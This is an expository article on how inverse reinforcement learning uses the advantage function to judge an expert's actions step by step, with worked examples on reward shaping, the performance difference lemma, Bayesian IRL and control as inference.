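# The Advantage Function as a Per-Step Optimality Signal in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

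## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does an advantage measure?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function expresses an agent's goal by assigning a number to each action the agent may take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the rewards, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The advantage function comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. It measures how much better or worse an action is, in the long run, than what the agent would typically do in the same situation. Several IRL methods use it to judge an expert's actions one at a time, including the method proposed in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gui and Doshi, 2023).

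People usually want to infer a reward because it is hard to write one by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list everything that matters, from red lights to pedestrians, and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. Recordings of human drivers are easier to get. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out other uses. Biologists have applied IRL to animal behaviour, and engineers apply it to imitation learning, where the aim is a machine that behaves like the expert. A wrong reward that happens to produce the expert's behaviour is good enough for imitation, but not for finding out what a person or an animal wants.

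### States, actions and returns

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the standard description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and its environment interact in a cycle of steps. At each step the agent is in a *state* s, which contains everything it needs to choose an action. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles and velocities of the joints. The agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with *transition probability* P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a *reward* r(s,a), a single number that may be negative. The agent's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that it takes action a in state s.

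The *return* from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step onward, each one shrunk by a further factor of γ for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

### Values and the advantage

A return belongs to one particular run, and chance may make the next run turn out differently. The *state value* averages over the runs. It is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there:

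V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The *action value* fixes the first action. It is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

The right-hand form splits the future into the reward of the present step and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. If we average Q over the actions the policy might choose, we get V back: V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a). The *advantage* is the gap between the two:

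A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive if the action is better than the policy's average in that state and negative if it is worse. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

A small problem from Santana illustrates this. An agent is either on hard ground or on sand, and at each step it can stay or try to move to the other place. The sand has food, and the agent earns a reward of +1 for each step it chooses to stay there. No other action earns a reward. Trying to leave the sand succeeds with probability 0.6, and trying to reach it from the hard ground succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent that chooses to stay on the hard ground slips onto the sand with probability 0.1. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose first that the agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability. Solving the equations above gives the sand a value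 of about 3.26. Staying there is worth 3.93 and trying to move is worth 2.58, so their advantages are +0.67 and −0.67.

If the agent instead follows the best policy, which is to get to the sand and stay, the value of the sand rises to 10. Staying is also worth 10, so its advantage drops to 0, while the advantage of moving is −1.66. Staying earns the same reward as before, but its advantage fell because it is now compared with a better policy. An advantage is therefore always relative to a policy. The advantage relative to an optimal policy is called the *optimal advantage* A*(s,a), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. It would be an ideal test of a single action, but computing it requires an optimal policy and the reward for which that policy is optimal.

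In practice an agent rarely knows the transition probabilities either, and has to estimate advantages from experience. The simplest estimate uses one observed step:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the *one-step advantage estimate*, or temporal-difference error. If V is correct, its average over the possible next states equals the advantage. A single sample also includes the randomness of that one transition.

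Actor-critic algorithms learn the policy and the values together. The actor is a neural network that holds the policy and chooses actions, and the critic is a network that predicts the return, as V or Q. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse. The older REINFORCE algorithm, as Santana describes it, has to wait until the end of an episode and then uses the whole return, which is noisy because it adds up the chance events of many steps. Actor-critic algorithms replace the later rewards with the critic's prediction, which reduces the noise but introduces any error the critic makes. Gui and Doshi take their value estimates from PPO, SAC and TD3, which are all actor-critic algorithms.

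### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is not given a reward function and has to find one that explains an expert's *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The expert can be a human or a machine. In Gui and Doshi's version, the learner has a limited number of demonstrations and cannot ask for more. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish plain imitation, which is about how an expert solves a task, from inverse reinforcement learning, which is about why the expert behaves that way. Knowing why may still be useful after the environment has changed and a copied routine no longer works.

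Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Their result for finite problems, in which the reward depends on the state alone, is a statement about advantages, though not in those words. Suppose the policy picks action a₁ in every state. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ for the table under another action a, and R for the list of rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

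(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the state values V under the policy. The condition therefore requires action a₁ to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those action a leads to. The immediate reward does not depend on the action, so the left side multiplied by γ equals −A(s,a). In this sense, a reward function explains the expert if no alternative action has a positive advantage under it.

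Many reward functions pass that test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because every advantage is then zero and every policy, including the expert's, is optimal. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best one by as much as possible, within a bound on the size of the rewards, and by adding a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. These are sensible tie-breakers, but the demonstrations don't show that the expert's real reward has either property.

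More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, they also show that combining observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Part of the ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, a family of changes to the reward that alter the rewards of single steps but leave the optimal policies unchanged.

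To infer reward from behaviour, every IRL method also assumes a *behavioural model*, a rule for how the expert's policy depends on the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate analyse three common models, in which the expert is perfectly optimal, chooses better actions with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), or maximises reward while keeping its actions as random as possible (maximum causal entropy). Human behaviour fits none of these exactly, and how much error this causes in the inferred reward is a separate question.

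### The adversarial recipe

Many current methods approach the problem through a classifier, C(s,a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The network's last layer produces an unbounded number x, which the *sigmoid* function turns into a probability:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5 and 2 to about 0.88. Its inverse is the *logit*, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9 has odds of nine to one and a logit of about 2.2.

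The adversarial method repeats the following loop, in the order used by Fu, Luo and Levine (*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) and by Gui and Doshi.

1. Run the learner's current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the classifier on a mixture of these pairs, with label 0, and pairs from the demonstrations, with label 1. The loss for a pair with label y is −y log C − (1 − y) log(1 − C), so an expert pair costs 0.11 if the classifier outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1.
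3. Update the reward from the classifier, so that pairs that look like the expert's pay more.
4. Improve the learner's policy on the new reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and go back to the start.

Santana illustrates one round with made-up scores. The learner's behaviour starts at 0.3, and a policy update raises it to 0.7. Retraining the classifier then lowers the score to 0.5, so the learner has to improve again. The methods differ mainly in the third step. Fu and colleagues use log C − log(1 − C), the logit of the classifier's output, whereas Gui and Doshi train a separate reward network to agree with the classifier.

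The recipe is older than either method, and its first purpose was imitation. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), asked why anyone who only wants good behaviour should pay for learning a reward on the way. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits state-action pairs about as often as the expert does, with visits discounted by γ. The reward plays the part of a set of prices on mismatches between the two sets of frequencies. GAIL aims at the frequencies directly and uses the classifier's output as a temporary training signal. (Their labels run the other way round, with the learner as 1; most later software uses the order given above.)

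On a simulated humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried. Behavioural cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, never got above 60 per cent of that performance.

GAIL ends with a policy but no usable reward. Suppose a state-action pair appears with frequency e in the expert's data and l in the learner's, and both supply equally many pairs. The best possible classifier then outputs e/(e + l). Fu and colleagues object that once the learner matches the expert, e equals l everywhere, so the output is 0.5 for every state and action. A reward computed from that output is the same at every step, so a new learner could not use it to tell good actions from bad ones. Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, builds a reward term into the classifier's formula so that an informative reward remains after the output has settled at 0.5.

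### Comparing two probabilities

Gui and Doshi's reward network has to agree with the classifier, and for that they need a measure of disagreement between two probabilities. They use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two yes-or-no distributions that give "yes" the probabilities q and p, it is

KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The KL divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. In one of Santana's exercises, an obstacle is present with probability 0.7. The divergence from the true probability is 0.022 for a model that estimates 0.6 and 0.082 for one that estimates 0.5. The order of the arguments matters, especially when a probability is near 0 or 1. For example, KL(0.5‖0.99) is about 1.61, while KL(0.99‖0.5) is 0.64. Gui and Doshi put the probability derived from the reward first and the classifier's output second.

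Both of these probabilities are meant to describe whether the action at one step was optimal, but it is not obvious how to derive the one on the reward's side. The classifier only estimates whether a step looks like the expert's, and its output changes as the learner improves, so an excellent action scores 0.5 once the learner has picked it up too. A return combines good and bad steps over a whole stretch of behaviour. The method has to estimate whether a single action was good from the recorded state, the recorded action and a reward function that is still being learned.

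## Why does the reward of a single step not show whether an action was optimal?

The reward of a single step does not show whether an action was optimal, because a good course of action sometimes requires accepting a lower reward first to gain more later. Gui and Doshi therefore judge recorded actions by their advantage instead of their reward. A problem with three states shows how misleading the reward can be.

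### A three-state example

An agent starts in state S and can reach two other states, M and G. Transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

- In S, *take* pays 1 and ends the episode, while *invest* pays −1 and leads to M.
- In M, *quit* pays 2 and ends the episode, while *wait* pays 0 and leads to G.
- In G, *collect* pays 10 and *leave* pays 0. Both end the episode.

We find the optimal values V* by working backwards from G. The agent can get at most 10 in G, so V*(G) = 10. In M, quitting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so V*(M) = 9. In S, taking is worth 1 and investing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, so V*(S) = 7.1. The agent should therefore invest, wait and collect. Subtracting each state's value from the values of its actions gives the optimal advantages.

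| State | Action | Reward | Q* | A* | Higher reward in its state? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | take | 1 | 1 | −6.1 | yes | no |
| S | invest | −1 | 7.1 | 0 | no | yes |
| M | quit | 2 | 2 | −7 | yes | no |
| M | wait | 0 | 9 | 0 | no | yes |
| G | collect | 10 | 10 | 0 | yes | yes |
| G | leave | 0 | 0 | −10 | no | no |

Picking the action with the higher reward is wrong in S and M and right only in G, where the episode is about to end. No reward threshold separates the optimal actions, whose rewards are −1, 0 and 10, from the mistakes, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. *Wait* and *leave* have the same reward, although *wait* is optimal and *leave* is the worst mistake in the problem, so no rule based on the reward alone can distinguish them.

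The missing information is the value of the next state. Suppose action a leads to state s′ and action b leads to state s″. The difference between their long-run values is

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = [r(s,a) − r(s,b)] + γ[V*(s′) − V*(s″)]

The reward for *invest* is 2 lower than the reward for *take*, but its future value is 8.1 higher, so its total value is 6.1 higher. Comparing rewards alone picks the wrong action when the difference in future value has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude.

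If γ = 0, the future term vanishes and the action with the highest reward is optimal. In the example, rewards rank the actions correctly in all three states when γ is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and about 0.45, *quit* is a mistake but *take* is still optimal, and above about 0.45 both are mistakes. The rewards don't change with γ, so the reward of 1 for *take* can't show whether it was optimal. The future term also vanishes if the agent's actions don't influence which state comes next. This is roughly true of a website choosing advertisements for unrelated visitors, but not of a robot or a driver.

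### Different rewards for the same behaviour

An IRL learner has a further difficulty, because it never sees the expert's rewards and many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Potential-based shaping produces a large family of them. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode has ended. The shaped reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change leaves the optimal policies as they were. The proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) takes a few lines. Add up the shaped rewards along a path, discounting as usual. The step into a state contributes Φ of that state with a plus sign, and the step out of it contributes the same amount with a minus sign, so everything in between cancels. After T steps, the return is

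G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term is zero if the episode has ended. Otherwise, it goes to zero as T grows, provided Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path that starts in s₀, so shaping can't change how courses of action rank.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out what follows for the values. Both Q(s,a) and V(s) fall by Φ(s), so their difference stays put:

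A′(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s,a)

This holds for the advantage relative to any policy, optimal or not.

The single-step rewards, by contrast, can become almost anything. Choose any number x(s) for each state, as the reward we would like the expert's action there to have. Now let Φ(s) be the expected discounted sum of r − x along the expert's path from s. By the same reasoning that splits a value into the present step and the rest, Φ(s) = r − x(s) + γE[Φ(s′)]. Rearranging gives

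r + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = x(s)

so the shaped reward of the expert's action is, on average over the next states, exactly the number we chose. The freedom amounts to one number per state. Once we have chosen those numbers, the unchanged advantages determine the average rewards of all the other actions.

In the three-state example, suppose we want the rewards to be −10 for *invest*, 1 for *wait* and 20 for *collect*. The recipe gives Φ(S) = 0 and Φ(M) = Φ(G) = −10. The table below shows the resulting rewards and those for another potential, Φ = V*.

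| Action | Original reward | Shaped with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(M) = Φ(G) = −10 | Shaped with Φ = V* | A* in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 1 | −6.1 | −6.1 |
| invest | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| quit | 2 | 12 | −7 | −7 |
| wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| collect | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| leave | 0 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

With the potential of 0 and −10, the worst mistake in the problem has a reward of 10 and the optimal first move has a reward of −10. The optimal state values become 7.1 in S, 19 in M and 20 in G, and subtracting them from the action values gives the same advantages as before. For example, the advantage of *quit* is still 12 − 19 = −7.

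The learner cannot determine from demonstrations which of these rewards the expert has. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose mistakes reveal how much worse the other actions are, behaves identically under every shaped version of a reward. If the learner used single-step rewards to judge whether actions were optimal, the result would depend on which version it happened to learn, whereas the optimal advantage is the same for every version.

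That stability also means that the reward cannot be fully recovered from A*. According to Skalse and colleagues, a complete table of A* determines the reward only up to shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without altering the action's average reward. In the example, each action has a single next state, so only shaping is possible, and the six advantages leave Φ(S), Φ(M) and Φ(G) undetermined.

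Shaping terms are also the only additions that preserve optimality in every environment and for every original reward. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this half of the 1999 theorem. If an added term does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some environment and some original reward, every policy that is optimal after the change was suboptimal before it.

The column for Φ = V* is an exception to the rule that a single step's reward doesn't show whether an action was optimal. When moves are deterministic, each shaped reward r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) equals Q* − V*, which is the optimal advantage A*. When moves are random, it equals A* on average. The optimal value of every state is now V* − V* = 0, so an agent gains nothing by giving up immediate reward to reach a particular state, and it behaves optimally by taking the highest immediate reward. Some IRL methods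 deliberately look for a reward of this form. But a designer would have to know V* already to write it down, and the demonstrations give no reason to think the expert's own reward has this form.

### Advantages add up to the difference in return

A test of single actions ought to agree with the final result when applied to a whole course of action. For the advantage, a lemma from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, makes the connection exact. Take any two policies, π and π̃, and a starting state s₀. Then

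V^π̃(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ E[A^π(sₜ,aₜ)]

By the *performance difference lemma*, the gap in return between two policies, π̃ and π, is a discounted sum of advantages, one for each step. The states and actions in the sum come from following π̃, while the advantages are relative to π.

The proof uses the same cancellation as shaping, with V^π as the potential. The advantage is the average of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s). Summing it along the path of π̃ leaves the return of π̃ minus V^π(s₀). The lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the same result by recursion, separating out the advantage of the first action and then repeating the argument from the next state.

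In the example, let π be the optimal policy and let π̃ choose *take* in S, for a reward of 1. The gap in return is 1 − 7.1 = −6.1, which is the advantage of *take*. A policy that invests and then quits earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, a gap of −6.3. The advantages along its path are 0 for *invest* and −7 for *quit*, and 0 + 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3. The whole loss therefore comes from *quit*, the step where the agent made its mistake. The rewards along the same path are −1 for *invest* and 2 for *quit*, which would wrongly suggest that the mistake was investing.

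If π is not optimal, an optimal action can have a negative advantage, even though the total over the whole path is still correct. Suppose a learner would take in S, quit in M and collect in G, so that its state values are 1, 2 and 10. The optimal course beats it by 7.1 − 1 = 6.1. Relative to this learner, *invest* has an advantage of (−1 + 0.9 × 2) − 1 = −0.2, *wait* has 9 − 2 = 7 and *collect* has 0. The discounted sum is −0.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.1, as the lemma requires. The expert's first action, *invest*, has a negative advantage because an agent that is going to quit in M would do slightly better not to invest. Only the optimal advantage is certain to be zero for every optimal action.

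Kakade and Langford wanted to improve a policy, which raises a related problem. The lemma's sum runs over the states that the better policy visits, but a learner usually gathers experience in the states that its current policy visits. A learner that always takes in S never reaches M, so it never finds the action with an advantage of 7. They therefore recommend starting the learner from a more even spread of states.

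### Earlier IRL methods already used long-run value

Gui and Doshi's reason for preferring the advantage is as old as the first IRL algorithms. Ng and Russell's condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the requirement that the expert's action has the highest action value in its state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the requirement as

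π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ [R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)]

Since R(s) is the same for every action, the immediate reward can't distinguish between actions. One action can be better than another only because of the future rewards it leads to. The matrix inequality of the previous section follows from this.

The condition is still in use. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, a reward r explains an optimal expert if there is some function v of the states such that, for every state and action,

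r(s,a) ≤ v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

and the expert's expected return from the start equals the average of v over the starting states. Moving everything to the left gives r + γE[v(s′)] − v(s) ≤ 0, so no action may have a positive advantage relative to v. By the cancellation argument, the equality condition makes the discounted sum of these advantages along the expert's path zero. Since none of them is positive, each one must be zero wherever the expert actually goes.

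Kim and colleagues then relax the equality for imperfect demonstrators, each of whom may fall short of the optimal return by up to a declared amount ε. In the performance difference lemma, ε limits the total loss. A demonstrator may incur that loss through one bad action or many slightly bad ones, so the limit alone does not show which recorded actions were optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the strict requirement with a probability. They argued that an expert who is trying to maximise total reward is more likely to choose an action the larger its Q* is. For a candidate reward R, the likelihood of observing action a in state s is

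P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a;R)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and α expresses confidence in the expert's ability. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert almost always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Bayes' theorem then combines this with a prior belief about rewards. If the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's entire policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this model, for a prior that favours rewards near zero.

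Scoring actions by Q* instead of r greatly changes what the learner infers. In the three-state example with its original reward and α = 1, scoring actions by exp(Q*) gives the path *invest*, *wait*, *collect* a probability of 0.997. Scoring them by exp(r) gives *invest* and *wait* a probability of 0.12 each, and the whole path 0.014. A learner using exp(r) would therefore treat a perfect demonstration as strong evidence against the true reward. It would prefer a reward under which *invest* has a higher immediate reward than *take*.

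There is a flaw in how Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula. Their expression for the probability of a reward given the data absorbs Z into an overall constant, which is exact only if Z is the same for every candidate reward. It usually isn't. In a problem that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q* by 1/(1 − γ), and therefore raises the score, although the expert's behaviour would be no different. Dividing by the sum over the actions available in the same state removes the problem:

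P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s,b)) = exp(αA*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αA*(s,b))

The two forms are equal because V*(s) appears in every term and cancels. Skalse and colleagues write the model in the second form, which shows that only the advantages matter.

Judging actions by long-run value takes a lot of computation, since Q* depends on the reward and the learner has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward it considers. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this computation by changing the candidate reward in small steps and keeping the optimal policy for the current one. After each step, they compute that policy's action values under the new reward, and they plan again only if some action now has a higher value than the policy's own choice, meaning a positive advantage. They can do this because they assume finitely many states and known transition probabilities.

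## How can "this action was optimal" be given a probability?

An advantage can be any number, but a classifier outputs a probability, so a method that compares the two must first turn the advantage into a probability. Most work on this question builds on Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial that treats the choice of actions as a problem of inference. Levine attaches a yes-or-no random variable Oₜ to each step. This *optimality variable* is 1 if the step was optimal, and its probability depends on the reward:

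p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ,aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ,aₜ))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that finding a policy from rewards and finding rewards from behaviour then become two queries of the same model.

The formula contains only the step's own reward, which is a poor measure of how good an action is. Gui and Doshi adopt the variable and first try exp(r), but drop exp(r) for this reason. Their objection is correct if exp(r) has to measure a step's optimality on its own, but Levine doesn't use it that way.

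### Why exp(r) is not short-sighted in Levine's model

Levine computes the probability of each action, given that the present step and all later steps are optimal. Suppose for now that transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. The probability that every step of a path is optimal is the product of the single-step probabilities, which equals the exponential of the path's total reward.

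The three-state example has four paths from S. *Take* earns a total of 1, and so does *invest* followed by *quit*. *Invest*, *wait*, *collect* earns 9, and *invest*, *wait*, *leave* earns −1. The exponentials of these totals are 2.7, 2.7, 8103 and 0.4, so the paths that begin with *invest* have 99.97 per cent of the weight. Counting only the rewards from the first step would give *invest* 12 per cent, and counting those from the first two steps would give it 53 per cent.

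The later steps therefore have to be included. In *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when some are missing. They train agents on short stretches of behaviour generated by a diffusion model, which they steer towards good behaviour. In their example, the model generates only three steps and a reward of 10 comes after the third, so steering by exp(r) misses that reward and favours the wrong path.

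Levine avoids listing every path by working backwards from the last step. The *backward message* β(s,a) is the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal if the agent takes a in s. A second message, β(s), is the average of β(s,a) over the actions, under a prior that Levine assumes to be uniform. At the last step, β(s,a) is exp(r(s,a)). At every earlier step,

β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a)β(s′)

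Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of an action:

p(a | s, this and all later O = 1) = p(a|s)β(s,a) / β(s)

Steps before the present one make no difference, because the state already contains everything that matters for the future. Levine takes logarithms, with Q(s,a) = log β(s,a) and V(s) = log β(s), and leaves out the constant prior. The result is

p(a | s, this and all later O = 1) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

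The new V is a soft version of the maximum. For action values of 9 and 2, it equals 9.001. The resulting policy maximises reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are, and Q − V is called the *soft advantage*. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the agent as choosing actions with probability exponential in the soft advantage.

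Gleave and Toyer also give the discounted form, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. With γ = 0.9, the three-state example works out as follows.

| State | Action | Soft Q | Soft V | Soft advantage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | collect | 10 | 10.000 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| G | leave | 0 | 10.000 | −10.000 | 0.00005 |
| M | wait | 9.000 | 9.001 | −0.001 | 0.999 |
| M | quit | 2 | 9.001 | −7.001 | 0.001 |
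| S | invest | 7.101 | 7.103 | −0.002 | 0.998 |
| S | take | 1 | 7.103 | −6.103 | 0.002 |

*Invest* gets a probability of 0.998, even though its reward is the lower of the two, because V(M) includes the reward for *collect*. Shaping doesn't change these probabilities. When the shaped reward gives −10 for *invest* and 1 for *take*, the ratio of exp(r) for *invest* to exp(r) for *take* is about 0.00002, but the soft advantage still gives *invest* 0.998.

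These figures are for a *temperature* of 1. Levine's more general version uses exp(r/α), where a higher temperature α gives more weight to randomness in the agent's choices. At α = 10, the probability of *invest* falls to 0.76. As α approaches 0, this probability approaches 1 and the soft equations become the ordinary ones.

Leaving out the prior makes V sum over the actions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) keeps the prior, so its V averages over them instead. The two versions agree if every episode has the same number of steps and actions. In the three-state example, summing gives *invest* a small bonus for leading to further choices, and averaging lowers its probability from 0.998 to 0.993.

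### Positive rewards and random moves

A probability can't exceed 1, so exp(r) is a valid probability only if no reward is positive. Levine points out that we can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them. If episodes differ in length, this can change which action looks best. Subtracting 10 in the three-state example makes *take* worth −9 and the path through *collect* worth −11 − 9 + 0 = −20, so taking now looks better. To prevent this, we have to extend every episode to three steps and give each step after the end a reward of −10. *Take* is then worth −26.1, which restores the original gap of 6.1. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* likewise includes an added pseudo-state in the subtraction, so all the values at a given step shift equally.

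Levine's other solution is to use exp(r) as a weight instead of a probability. The inference depends only on the ratios between the weights of different paths, so the result is the same and the rewards can have any sign.

Random moves cause a more serious problem. The exact messages give

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

and the exponential lets the best outcome dominate. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise to a state worth −10. The average is −9.8, but the formula gives 5.4, so the agent would prefer this gamble to a certain 0. The reason is that the calculation assumes everything went well, including the agent's luck. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes the same point about training on successful runs: a learner can copy the actions from those runs but can't reproduce the luck.

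Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed and letting only the policy adapt, which restores the ordinary average E[V(s′)]. The formula exp(Q − V) stays the same, but when transitions are random it only approximates the exact conditional probability. The correction already affects the discounted figures above, because Levine interprets discounting as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step. Exact conditioning would give *invest* a probability of 0.9996.

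### The probability that an action really is optimal

Nothing in the three-state example is unknown, so *invest* is certainly optimal. The 0.998 is how often an agent that values some randomness would choose it. This number is easy to mistake for a degree of belief, and two DeepMind papers object to the framework for that reason.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a one-step problem with many actions. One action gives a reward of 1, another gives either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The uncertain action has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal. But its expected reward is 0, so with ten actions and a temperature of 1, the exponential formula gives it a probability of only about 0.04. The eight actions with rewards slightly below 1 can't be optimal, yet the formula gives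 them a combined probability of about 0.85.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines the belief that an action is optimal as the probability, given what the agent knows, that an optimal policy would reach this state and take this action. In the paper's example, an agent can walk along a chain of states, with a small penalty per step, or leave at any time without penalty. The reward at the far end is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first step along the chain has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal. But if that step was optimal, the reward must be +1, so walking on is certain to be optimal. An agent that takes this into account needs two episodes on average to reach the end, whereas one that ignores it leaves with probability one half at every state, so the expected number of episodes grows exponentially with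 the length of the chain.

In Levine's model, earlier steps have no influence because the rewards are known. An IRL learner doesn't know the rewards, like the agent on the chain. If the expert is competent, a first move that sacrifices immediate reward is evidence of a large reward later. With a posterior over rewards, such as the one Ramachandran and Amir compute, the learner could give "this action was optimal" a literal probability by adding up the posterior probability of every reward for which A*(s,a) = 0. This takes a lot of computation because the learner must solve a separate planning problem for each reward. Tarbouriech and colleagues also find their version intractable and use an approximation instead.

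### Four readings of "optimal"

Gui and Doshi use a score that takes less computation, the sigmoid of the one-step advantage estimate, σ(r + γV(s′) − V(s)), and compare it with a classifier's output. This is the fourth reading of "optimal", and the four do not all give the same result for the first move of the three-state example.

| Reading | invest | take |
|---|---|---|
| exp(r), scaled to sum to 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
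| exp(soft advantage) | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| σ(A*) | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| σ(advantage over a random policy) | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Classifier, learner still acting at random | 0.54 | 0 |
| Classifier, learner matches the expert | 0.5 | no data |

The exponential of the soft advantage is a distribution over actions, so actions share the probability. If all ten available actions are equally good, each gets 0.1, even though all ten are optimal. With continuous actions, it is a probability density, which can exceed 1. The sigmoid scores each action separately, as we would expect for a yes-or-no variable, and equally good actions don't reduce each other's scores.

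The optimal advantage A* is never positive, so its sigmoid σ(A*) never exceeds σ(0) = 0.5. An optimal action therefore scores exactly 0.5, which for a probability would normally mean complete uncertainty. The exponential would suit A* better, since exp(A*) is 1 for every optimal action and less than 1 for every other action.

Foffano and colleagues chose the sigmoid because the advantage in their method can be positive, which would make the exponential greater than 1. They measure advantage relative to the agent's current policy, so it averages zero over that policy's choices. Their example confuses this with the optimal advantage. They describe a policy that picks between two actions with equal probability, but they report advantages of −7 and 0, which don't average zero. These are optimal advantages, which the sigmoid converts to 0.001 and 0.5. Relative to the policy they describe, the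 advantages would be −3.5 and +3.5, with scores of 0.03 and 0.97.

A score above 0.5 is therefore possible only if the policy can still improve, and it means the action beats the policy's average. With three or more actions, a second-best action can also score above 0.5. An optimal action can also score below 0.5. For example, the learner from the previous section would *take* in S and *quit* in M. Relative to its policy, *wait* scores 0.999, but *invest* has an advantage of −0.2 and scores 0.45, less than the 0.5 for *take*.

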